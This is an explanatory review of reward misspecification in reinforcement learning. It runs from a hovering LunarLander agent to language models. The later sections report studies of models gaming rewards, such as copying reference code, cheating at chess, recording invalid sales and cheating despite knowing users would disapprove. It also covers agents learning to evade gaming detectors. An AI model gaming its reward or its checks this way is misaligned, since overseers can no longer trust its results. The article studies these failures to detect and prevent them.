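The best weights for PPO were far from the standard ones. The search cut the weights on distance, speed and tilt from 100 each to about 3, 1 and 0.2, and left the 100 points for landing or crashing unchanged, so the agent received much less guidance on the way down. The smaller weights may have worked partly because the discount factor was 0.999, and at that value hovering loses about as much as crashing.

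Measuring task success separately from the reward can also expose a faulty reward. In Wipe, a simulated robot arm cleans dirt off a table. Dierkes and colleagues found that the arm could score more by leaving some dirt and staying in contact with the table than by finishing quickly. When they tuned the reward weights, the amount of dirt removed rose from 101 to 108, but the score under the original reward fell from 108 to 77. Tuning the weights and the settings together raised the amount removed to 136, close to the maximum of 142. Most of that improvement came from the settings, since tuning them alone reached 132 even with the faulty reward.

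### Rewards written by language models

Language models can write the whole reward as program code. Eureka, an influential early system, gives a model the simulator's source code and asks for several rewards. It trains an agent on each, picks the best reward and asks the model to improve it, as Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) explain in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. Text2Reward relies more on people. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that users watch the trained agent and describe what it does wrong, and the model revises the reward.

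Such a search picks the reward that leads to the highest score on a chosen measure. This reduces gaming if the measure captures the intended task, but otherwise the agent may game the measure instead. Eureka needs a person to supply the measure. For the Ant and Humanoid robots, Cardenoso and Caarls used average forward speed, which gives running and sliding along on the hips the same score if the robot moves equally fast.

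Cardenoso and Caarls's system, LEARN-Opt, has the language model write the measures as well as the reward, and three evaluation programs vote on the best reward. This saves work, but the same mistake about the task could end up in both the reward and the measure. Cardenoso and Caarls therefore judged the results with measures written by people. They ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks, including Cartpole and a hovering quadcopter. On every task, both systems did worse on average than the simulator's standard reward. The best of LEARN-Opt's ten runs beat the standard reward on three tasks, but finding that run required the human-written measures.

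*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes better use of earlier attempts by organising them as a tree and expanding the most promising branches. The paper reports strong results on 17 control tasks. Training results guide the search, so it still needs a good measure.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* found that one of the two most common faults in rewards written by language models was "reward flooding", in which an agent can collect so many points for partial progress that it never needs to finish the task. The paper's remedy is to train an agent briefly, check whether it combines a high return with a low success rate, and ask the model to correct the reward. In a grid world where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, this method raised the success rate to 97.6%, from 2.3% without extra rewards. In a simpler grid world with lava to avoid, agents did worse with the extra rewards.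 They succeeded 64% of the time without them, 38% with the model's first attempt and 54% after corrections.

These figures may overstate how much the corrections help. When the first prompt warned the model about common faults, none of six comparisons showed a statistically reliable benefit from correcting the reward afterwards. Writing four rewards and keeping the best worked about as well as correction. The check also gave false alarms in HalfCheetah and Hopper, where the agent has no goal to reach, so a low success rate is not a sign of a faulty reward.

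## How can a stuck or gamed policy be detected?

A designer who watches only the average return can easily miss a hovering lander. When an agent that used to fall to the ground learns to hover near the pad, its return rises by about 100 points and then levels off, much as it would if the agent had learned to land. Records of how each episode ended distinguish hovering from landing. A few quick tests then help show whether the reward or the training is at fault. Researchers have also built automatic detectors, with mixed results.

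### What to record

Agents that behave very differently can have the same average return. If the lander starts at rest, an agent that hovers near the pad in every episode averages about −40, and so does an agent that lands in 27% of its episodes and falls freely in the rest. Only the second agent has landings to learn from.

The discounted return is no better a guide. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns for landing and for hovering near the pad differ by only about 24 points, measured from the start of the episode. The random push at the start can easily make a larger difference.

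The most useful number is the success rate. *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it in the usual way, as the share of evaluation episodes in which the agent completes the task within the time limit. A reliable estimate needs many episodes. In the same paper, a moving average of the success rate over ten episodes mostly lies between 60% and 80% and sometimes approaches 100%. If the true rate is 70%, an average of ten episodes has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so chance alone could produce swings of that size. If an agent lands in none of 100 test episodes, its true success rate is probably below 3%.

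Users of LunarLander have to measure success themselves, because *lunar_lander.py* returns an empty info dictionary after each step and uses the same termination flag for a landing and a crash. The last reward distinguishes a landing from a crash, but it doesn't show whether the lander came down on the pad, so the designer should also record its final horizontal position. In the rescaled coordinates, the flags stand 0.2 units to either side of the centre.

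The designer can easily recalculate the components of the reward. In the version with on-off engines, the designer can calculate the fuel penalty from the number of engine firings. The other terms require only the agent's first and last observations in each episode.

The table shows how typical episodes would look in such a record, for a lander that starts at rest.

| Behaviour | Steps | Ending | Last reward | Fuel penalty | Legs on the ground at the end | Return |
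|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lands on the pad | about 175 | terminated | +100 | 30 | both | about +230 |
| Rests on the pad but keeps firing a side engine | 1,000 | truncated | close to 0 | 55 | both | about +105 |
| Flies down, then crashes | about 100 | terminated | −100 | 17 | varies | about +14 |
| Hovers just above the pad | 1,000 | truncated | close to 0 | 172 | none | about −40 |
| Falls freely and crashes | about 70 | terminated | −100 | 0 | varies | about −140 |
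| Hovers at the starting height | 1,000 | truncated | close to 0 | 172 | none | −172 |

A high share of truncated episodes is the quickest warning sign, and leg contact then shows whether the lander was hovering or resting on the pad with an engine running. A record of leg contact would have shown what Dornala's lander was doing in its long episodes. The fuel penalty per step is less helpful because descending and hovering landers both lose about 0.17 points a step and differ only in the total.

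The same ambiguity occurs outside control tasks. *ScienceIDE* (2026) tested language-model agents on problems in scientific software. Qwen used up its whole budget on 37.3% of attempts, and its failures took 48.5 minutes on average. Haiku never used up its budget, and its failures took 7.7 minutes on average. The paper warns that "termination status alone cannot establish why an agent stopped".

Researchers should also plot each of these measures separately for every random seed, because an average can hide a few failed runs, as it did for PPO in Yang's windy task. If one run in five gets stuck, the chance of seeing no stuck runs is 51% with three seeds and 11% with ten.

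### Testing a lander that hovers

Watching recorded episodes takes a few minutes and often reveals the behaviour. The designer should pick episodes from across the range of returns and lengths, since a video of the best one may show a rare success. It also helps to watch the policy both when it samples its actions randomly, as usual, and when it always takes the most probable action. If it lands only without the randomness, exploration noise is causing the failures. A lander that climbs above the top of the screen disappears from the video but keeps flying.

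The next test compares the agent with a reference that does the task, such as the hand-written landing program in LunarLander's source file. This program tilts the lander towards the pad by at most 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees). It aims for a height of 0.55 times the horizontal distance to the pad, so the target height falls to zero as the lander moves over the pad.

When the lander is upright and directly above the pad, the program fires the main engine only if

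falling speed > height + 0.1

with both on the rescaled measure. The lander therefore slows down as it descends and touches the ground at a speed of about 0.1. A motionless lander never meets the condition, so the program can't get stuck in a hover over the pad.

The demonstration in the source file runs without the 1,000-step limit, which is set elsewhere. For a fair comparison, the program and the agent should both fly with the limit and from the same random starts. By the earlier comparison test, the training is at fault if the program lands and earns more than the agent, and the reward is at fault if it lands and earns less. The designer should compare both total and discounted returns, since they can rank the program and the agent differently. If the program often crashes, perhaps because of wind, the designer needs a better program for the comparison.

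Starting the agent near the goal shows whether it can land at all. The hand-written program can fly the lander down and then hand over control, so the designer doesn't have to change the starting position in the code. An agent that lands from there but not from the top of the screen has trouble with the approach. If the agent keeps hovering, the designer can test it further by switching the engines off for ten frames before it takes over. From a height of 0.1, the lander drops about a third of the way to the ground in that time, which leaves just enough room to brake.

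The share of these drops that end in a landing estimates the success rate *q* in the two-parameter model. If it is well below the 38% threshold, the agent needs practice or a different incentive. If it is well above, the likely causes of the hovering are a critic that undervalues landing or a policy with too little randomness to try it. A hundred drops give a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, and the threshold depends on the delay before the landing bonus, so a share close to the threshold is inconclusive.

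A change of discount factor tests whether discounting is what makes the hover attractive. The designer should train new agents for this, since one that has almost stopped trying to land may take very long to change. Suppose agents with several seeds hover at 0.99 but land at 0.999. Discounting was then probably the main cause. If they still hover, there are other possible causes:

- The agents may rarely attempt a landing, which the drop test and a count of descents can confirm.
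- The reward may favour hovering, as it does with a large enough survival bonus.
- The program may treat the time limit as a termination. At a discount factor of 0.999, an average critic prediction near −63 for a hovering lander, instead of about −170, points to this mistake.

A designer can tell a hovering lander from a slow one by running the finished policy with a longer time limit, which requires no retraining. If the designer doubles the limit to 2,000 steps, a hovering lander stays up for all 2,000 and its fuel penalty doubles to about 344 points, while a slow lander comes down in the extra time. This test would show how many of Yang's landers that timed out in wind were still on their way to the pad.

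The effect of changing the limit during training is harder to interpret. If the program handles truncation correctly, the limit doesn't alter the estimated value of hovering. But shorter episodes give the agent more fresh starts in the same number of steps, which can also change its behaviour, so a change doesn't prove that the program handles the limit wrongly.

### When more capable agents do worse

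Another test is to train a larger network or train for longer. A stuck lander should improve, whereas an agent with a faulty reward may get worse at the intended task as its return rises. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic study of this second pattern in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated environments, trained agents on each and scored them with a separate true reward.

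The environments were road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin treatment for diabetes, and Riverraid, an Atari game in which the agent flies a plane. The faults were of three types:

- **Misweighting.** The proxy includes the right considerations but gives one too little weight. One traffic proxy penalises lane changes too lightly.
- **Wrong concept.** The proxy measures something different from what the designer cares about, such as average speed instead of journey time. Pan and colleagues call this an ontological fault.
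- **Wrong scope.** The proxy measures the right thing in too small an area, such as speed only near the point where a side road joins the motorway.

Pan and colleagues varied the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. With five of the nine proxy rewards, the true reward fell as the network grew. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at some size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. In the traffic task, for example, small networks let a car join the motorway, but larger ones blocked the ramp. Extrapolating from the small networks would have given a designer little warning of these changes.

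The diabetes case involved no such jump. Larger networks lowered the patient's health risk, which was the proxy, but used more insulin. The true reward was the patient's expected cost, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. At those prices, extra insulin saves money only if fewer than about 4,200 units prevent one visit. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the designer wanted the cheapest treatment.

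Pan and colleagues also varied other aspects of capability. In Riverraid, longer training at first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true reward. In the traffic task, agents with finer control of their acceleration earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward.

In Riverraid, by contrast, when the plane was rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and also scored more points in the game. However, some agents found a bug that halted the plane at the beginning of the level while the game kept running. They survived without flying anywhere, much like the hovering lander, although the lander does not rely on a bug.

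A strong positive correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward is poor evidence that an agent isn't gaming its reward. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 episodes for each policy they examined, and in most cases it was strongly positive even where the true reward had fallen. It was usually lower after training than near the beginning, but still high.

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

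Pan and colleagues then asked whether a program could spot the bad policies without seeing the true reward. Their benchmark, Polynomaly, gives the program a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable but not optimal. The program must decide whether another policy is acceptable or problematic. One author had labelled the policies based on their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones.

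The detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its action probabilities with those the trusted policy would have in the same state. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance, which for a choice among several actions is

H = 1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities the two policies give to action i. The distance is 0 if the policies agree and 1 if they never choose the same action. Suppose a hovering lander fires its main engine with a probability of 57%, while a trusted policy in the same state would let it sink and fire with a probability of only 10%. If both otherwise do nothing, the distance is about 0.14.

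Comparing the policies in the same state matters because a lander descending at a steady speed fires its engine as often as a hovering one. A detector that compared only how often each fires overall could miss the difference.

The table gives the results as AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen problematic policy than to a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%. Two detectors average the differences over an episode, one using the Hellinger distance and the other using a similar measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The third uses the range of the Hellinger distances.

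| Task | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, misweighting | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, wrong scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, wrong concept | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, misweighting | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, wrong concept | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

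Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The range worked best on the two tasks with a wrong concept, and the averages worked better on the other three. But a designer could use that pattern to choose a detector only if they already knew the type of fault.

There are also very few policies. In the first task, seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones make only 21 pairs, so reversing one pair changes the result by almost five percentage points.

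Pan and colleagues also report the best F1 score, which combines *precision*, the share of flagged policies that are problematic, and *recall*, the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. All three detectors reach an F1 of 0.824 in the first task. Flagging all ten policies would give the same score, since precision would be 0.7 and recall 1, and (2 × 0.7 × 1)/(0.7 + 1) is 0.824.

This approach measures how much a policy differs from the trusted one, not how bad it is, so a lander that descended faster and more safely than the trusted policy might also trigger an alarm. If designers penalised an agent whenever the detector flagged it, the agent could learn to avoid the alarm while keeping the bad behaviour. Pan and colleagues say that detectors used this way would have to withstand being optimised against.

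### Evaluator stress tests

A more recent paper, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), tests for gaming by changing details that should not affect a fair score and checking whether the score changes. The test is meant to separate real improvement from the exploitation of weaknesses such as physics bugs. It had a reported 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms.

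These figures almost certainly come from an earlier set of six detectors, not the stress test. The original version of the paper, from July 2025, was a broad study of reward hacking that combined these detectors, one for each category of misbehaviour. It reported the same precision and recall on the same number of episodes. The January 2026 revision has a new title and attributes the figures to the stress test, but two different methods are very unlikely to agree to a tenth of a percentage point on both measures. The revision also applies the stress test to language models and reports a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6% on 1,200 labelled examples.

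Experts judged that 21.3% of the labelled episodes, or about 459, contained reward hacking. With the reported precision and recall, the six detectors would have caught about 375 of these, missed 84 and wrongly flagged 103 other episodes, or about 6% of those without reward hacking.

A much larger share of alarms would be false if hacking were rare. If only 2% of episodes contained hacking and the detectors were just as accurate, then in 10,000 episodes they would catch about 163 of the 200 cases and raise nearly 600 false alarms, so almost four out of five alarms would be false. In the original experiments, raising the detectors' confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 increases precision to 85–90% but lowers recall to 65–70%.

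Specification gaming was the easiest category to detect, with 82.3% precision and 87.1% recall. The evaluation held out whole combinations of environment and algorithm, which is a fairer test than holding out random episodes. The study reports its overall AUROC inconsistently, as 0.808 in one place and 0.863 in another. It also used the detectors to label about 13,000 more episodes, so the hacking rates in that set can't confirm the detectors' accuracy.

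A stress test might well miss a hovering lander, because hovering doesn't depend on a bug and a robust hover would earn about the same return after small changes to the engine's power or the starting push. Shihab and colleagues also track the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. If the true reward is the success rate and the lander never lands, the true reward is zero in every episode and the correlation is undefined.

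### The need for a separate measure of the task

All these detectors need some measure of the intended task besides the proxy reward. Pan and colleagues needed people to approve a trusted policy and used the true reward to label the others. The study with six detectors relied on expert labels and lists the need for a well-defined true objective as a limitation. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient needs someone's ranking of episodes, and the provable early-stopping rule needs a limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward.

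The proxy reward can't supply this measure, because it doesn't show what the designer wanted. A detector given only the reward and the flight couldn't distinguish an unwanted hover from the one that Li and Maulik trained on purpose.

For a lander, a designer can easily measure success separately from the reward by testing whether the lander is at rest, upright and between the flags. This check stays useful only if the designer doesn't also train on it or search through many rewards for the one that scores best on it. People can judge success when no such formula exists, but they make mistakes too, as they did when a simulated hand only appeared to grasp an object.

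A separate measure can also miss the same factor as the reward. In the COVID task, the agent imposed restrictions early, while few people were visibly ill, because the proxy reward omitted the political cost of doing so. Pan and colleagues detected the fault because they had included that cost in the true reward. A designer who had never thought of political cost would have left it out of both rewards.

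## Do these small failures say anything about larger AI systems?

There are good reasons to doubt that we can learn much about larger AI systems from a hovering lander. Its policy is a small network that starts out acting at random and has no understanding of landing. A person wrote its reward, and anyone can recompute every term. Better tuning usually solves the problem, as it did for Yang's PPO agent. A large language model has learned from a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, so it may fail for quite different reasons.

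These failures may be relevant to larger AI systems because the training methods are similar. Developers also train language models with policy gradients, often with GRPO, so a model can't learn from an answer it never produces. The rewards are proxies too. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from an institute that campaigns on AI risk, gives the example of using passing tests as a proxy for working code.

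### Copied code

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained language models to write GPU kernels, which are small programs that run calculations on graphics processors. The model receives a working reference program and must replace it with faster code. Incorrect code scores 0, while correct code scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to the reference, so code that runs equally fast scores 1.3.

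An early run used a 7-billion-parameter model, which was too weak for the task. It failed to learn and often copied the reference program. Baronio and colleagues think the copies were probably the only answers that earned any reward, so training reinforced them.

GRPO makes this worse because it computes each answer's advantage by taking its score, subtracting the average score of the answers sampled for the same task, and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. If one of 16 answers is a copy that scores 1.3 and the rest score 0, the copy's advantage is √15, or about 3.9, and it would be the same if the copy scored only 0.1.

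A lander that can't yet land is in a similar position, because hovering scores better than its failed attempts. But a skilled lander scores more by landing, whereas a kernel the model writes itself scores more than a copy only if it runs faster than the reference. Even the finished Kevin model, with eight rounds of revision, matched or beat the reference in only 15% of its attempts, and copying would have scored higher in the other 85%. The original reward was therefore partly at fault, and even a more skilled model would often have scored higher by copying.

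Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger model, with 32 billion parameters, but it also gamed some tasks by rewriting the easy operations and leaving the slow ones alone. They therefore gave a score of 0 to answers that used the reference's library functions. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) calls such correct but trivial solutions "lazy optimization" and distinguishes them from reward hacking. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports six types of hack in a much stronger model.

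Other results from Kevin resemble those from small control tasks. When Baronio and colleagues rewarded code for merely compiling, the model produced code that compiled but didn't necessarily work. When they raised the reward for correctness from 0.3 to 1, it wrote correct code but optimized it less for speed. Removing the correctness reward stalled learning. The survival bonus in Walker2D showed the same pattern.

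With only one try per task, the model also avoided risky optimisations. Baronio and colleagues then let it revise its code over several rounds and gave early versions credit for later improvements. The best of 16 attempts on each task now averaged 1.10 times the reference speed, up from 0.85, and the model solved the same share of tasks. A failed attempt could now earn reward by leading to a better one, which had much the same effect as reducing the lander's crash penalty.

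### A model that stops answering

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe the closest match to hovering in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They studied a scoring rule meant to discourage false answers, in which a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and declining to answer earns 0. If *q* is the probability of being right, answering scores better on average than declining only when *q* exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is about 82% when λ is 4.5.

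If the model answers with probability *p*, the gradient for its tendency to answer is

p(1 − p)((1 + λ)q − λ)

The two-parameter lander model has the same form, *p*(1 − *p*)(220*q* − 83). In both cases, learning almost stops once *p* is close to 0. Developers often add a penalty for departing from the original model, which is meant to prevent such drift. Che and colleagues show that the penalty's gradient contains the same factor, *p*(1 − *p*), so it also shrinks as *p* approaches 0.

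Che and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering a separate set of easy questions fell from 1.000 to below 0.01. When they forced it to answer those questions, it still got 94–97% of them right. As a model like this stops answering, its average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

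A lander that succeeded so often would go back to landing, but the language model didn't start answering again, apparently because what it learned from the hard questions spread to the easy ones through shared parameters. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones in all three runs. Schaul and colleagues had described this kind of interference in much simpler tasks.

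A model with 7 billion parameters also stopped answering within ten steps, but it started again after more than 6,000. Although this was only one run, it is consistent with a long plateau rather than a permanent failure.

Penalties for wrong answers don't always make a model stop answering altogether. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives an example on logic puzzles in which a penalty cut wrong answers from 48.4% to 7.8%, and the model declined to answer 70.3% of the time. Che and colleagues point out that ordinary training data may not meet their condition that a model loses points by answering everything.

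Their remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, so it can't avoid practising answers, just as a lander that starts close to the ground can't avoid practising landings. A program withholds the low-confidence answers only after training. With this method, the larger model answered 98% of questions with 94% accuracy.

### Safety gridworlds in text

The AI Safety Gridworlds are nine small tasks from 2017. In some of them, the agent's proxy reward differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the tasks to text and first tested four language models without training them on the tasks.

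Two of the tasks show how the proxy reward differs from the hidden score. In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut across a forbidden square. The hidden score always penalises this, but the proxy reward penalises it only when a supervisor is present. In Boat Race, the agent earns proxy reward for crossing arrows in the right direction, while the hidden score measures progress round the track.

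| Model | Absent Supervisor, proxy | Absent Supervisor, hidden | Boat Race, proxy | Boat Race, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 | 0.4 | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 | 5.4 | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Çağatan and Zhao call the gaps specification gaming, but their prompts included neither a goal nor a reward. The models had no information about what earned points, so these scores can't show that the models were pursuing the proxy. When the prompt included an instruction to complete laps in Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0.

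The training experiments are more informative. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the tasks:

- **Absent Supervisor.** The largest model reached a proxy reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Both had started below −60, so training improved the intended behaviour while opening a gap between the two measures.
- **Boat Race.** The two larger models learned to move back and forth over one arrow. They earned about 22 points of proxy reward and had a hidden score near 0.
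- **Island Navigation.** Most models walked into the water, which ended the episode. Every step loses a point, so a quick failure scored better than a long, unsuccessful search for the goal. In one run, the largest model learned to reach the goal.
- **Distributional Shift.** Models of all sizes learned to cope with a changed layout.

Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, arguing that a competent model goes straight to the nearest reward and never tries the safe route. They tested four remedies. Giving credit for individual steps instead of whole episodes made no difference in the two tasks where they tried it. In Absent Supervisor, a prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut, and showing the model ten past steps instead of two didn't help. A small entropy bonus had no effect on the failures in any task, and a bonus ten times larger made the models' output incoherent.

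Better exploration could not have fixed Absent Supervisor, however. The flaw is in the reward: when the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns the most proxy reward, so an agent that tried both routes would still choose it. Boat Race comes very close to having the same flaw, because proper laps earn about 24 points and the back-and-forth movement about 22, which gives an agent little reason to switch. Only Island Navigation resembles a hovering lander, because the intended behaviour earns far more but the agent doesn't find it. For that kind of failure, the experiments are evidence only against step-by-step credit and entropy bonuses as fixes.

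### Does reinforcement learning increase gaming?

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its user doesn't want. In one, a sales assistant that is short of its quota can record an invalid sale. The researchers tested leading models from 2025, and all of them gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least.

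To study the effect of reinforcement learning for reasoning, the researchers compared four pairs of openly available models, each with one version from before this training and one from after it. The rate of gaming was higher after training in all four pairs, with increases from 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others.

Some of this increase may come from greater ability, since the earlier versions sometimes couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to game it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell whether training had rewarded similar exploits or had taught a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

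Allowing more reasoning raised the rate of specification gaming slightly in all six models tested, although the error bars overlapped for three. Instructing a model not to use a particular exploit usually lowered the rate but didn't eliminate gaming. Designers can only give that instruction for exploits they already know about.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a much larger difference between two models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of cases, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose later training relied on reinforcement learning. The rest of their training also differed, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap. Two Claude models whose training included reinforcement learning had a rate of 0% on the standard tasks, which suggests that such training doesn't always lead to frequent gaming.

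Thaman also made the tasks harder while leaving the same shortcuts available. The typical honest solution took 23 steps instead of 12, and all 13 models, including the two Claude models, gamed the tasks more often. This fits the lander calculation, in which avoiding the task becomes more attractive as the chance of success falls.

### Exploits from the first attempt

A language model may start a new task with an exploit it learned earlier, whereas a lander has to discover hovering during its own training. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa (2026) found that if just 1% of the examples in an earlier stage of training contained reward hacking, the behaviour could return during reinforcement learning. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* reports that when models had to beat a chess program, reasoning models such as o1-preview often cheated by default, while GPT-4o did so only after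 being told that normal play wouldn't work.

The lander's observations contain nothing about what the designer wanted, but a language model may represent it. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR reports that models cheated on its tasks but showed awareness that users wouldn't approve.

Researchers disagree about what drives specification gaming in language models. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that reasoned explicitly about reward. In the forum debate *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one side attributes odd behaviour to a collection of habits left over from training, and the other argues that the evidence increasingly contradicts this. If the first side is right, gaming in language models is more like hovering.

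More capable systems still have this problem. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it warns that factors other than a model's own tendencies also affect this rate.

### Which lessons carry over

The details of these failures don't carry over to larger systems. The 38% threshold depends on the lander's rewards and discount factor, so it can't be used to predict what a language model will do. Better tuning may be enough to fix a lander, but it won't help if a model has learned that an exploit earns more reward than doing the task as intended. Small benchmarks also can't show how often larger systems game their rewards, so researchers have to measure that directly.

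Larger models can also get stuck the way an unskilled agent does in a small benchmark. With both Kevin and the model that stopped answering, training reinforced a safe alternative before the model had learned when or how to do the task.

Larger systems also need a measure of success that is separate from the reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to answer questions about charts but rewarded only for the format of its answers. Its reward rose to 4.7 times its original level, while its accuracy rose to only 1.1 times.

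Designers can also fix the environment, as they can in Humanoid by restoring the height rule. Thaman restricted access to files and checked the models' work more strictly, which cut the rate of gaming from 6.5% to 0.8% with almost no loss of task success. Such measures may miss exploits that nobody has seen yet.

Designers of larger systems may not be able to rely on correcting the reward as problems appear. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a proposal to do this with user feedback and argues that it won't work. The faulty rewards that people submitted for Hungry Thirsty give that objection some support. A designer can see a lander hovering in any recording, but a language model that can work out what its users want to see may produce answers that only look right. The users' feedback would then reward the fault instead of correcting it.
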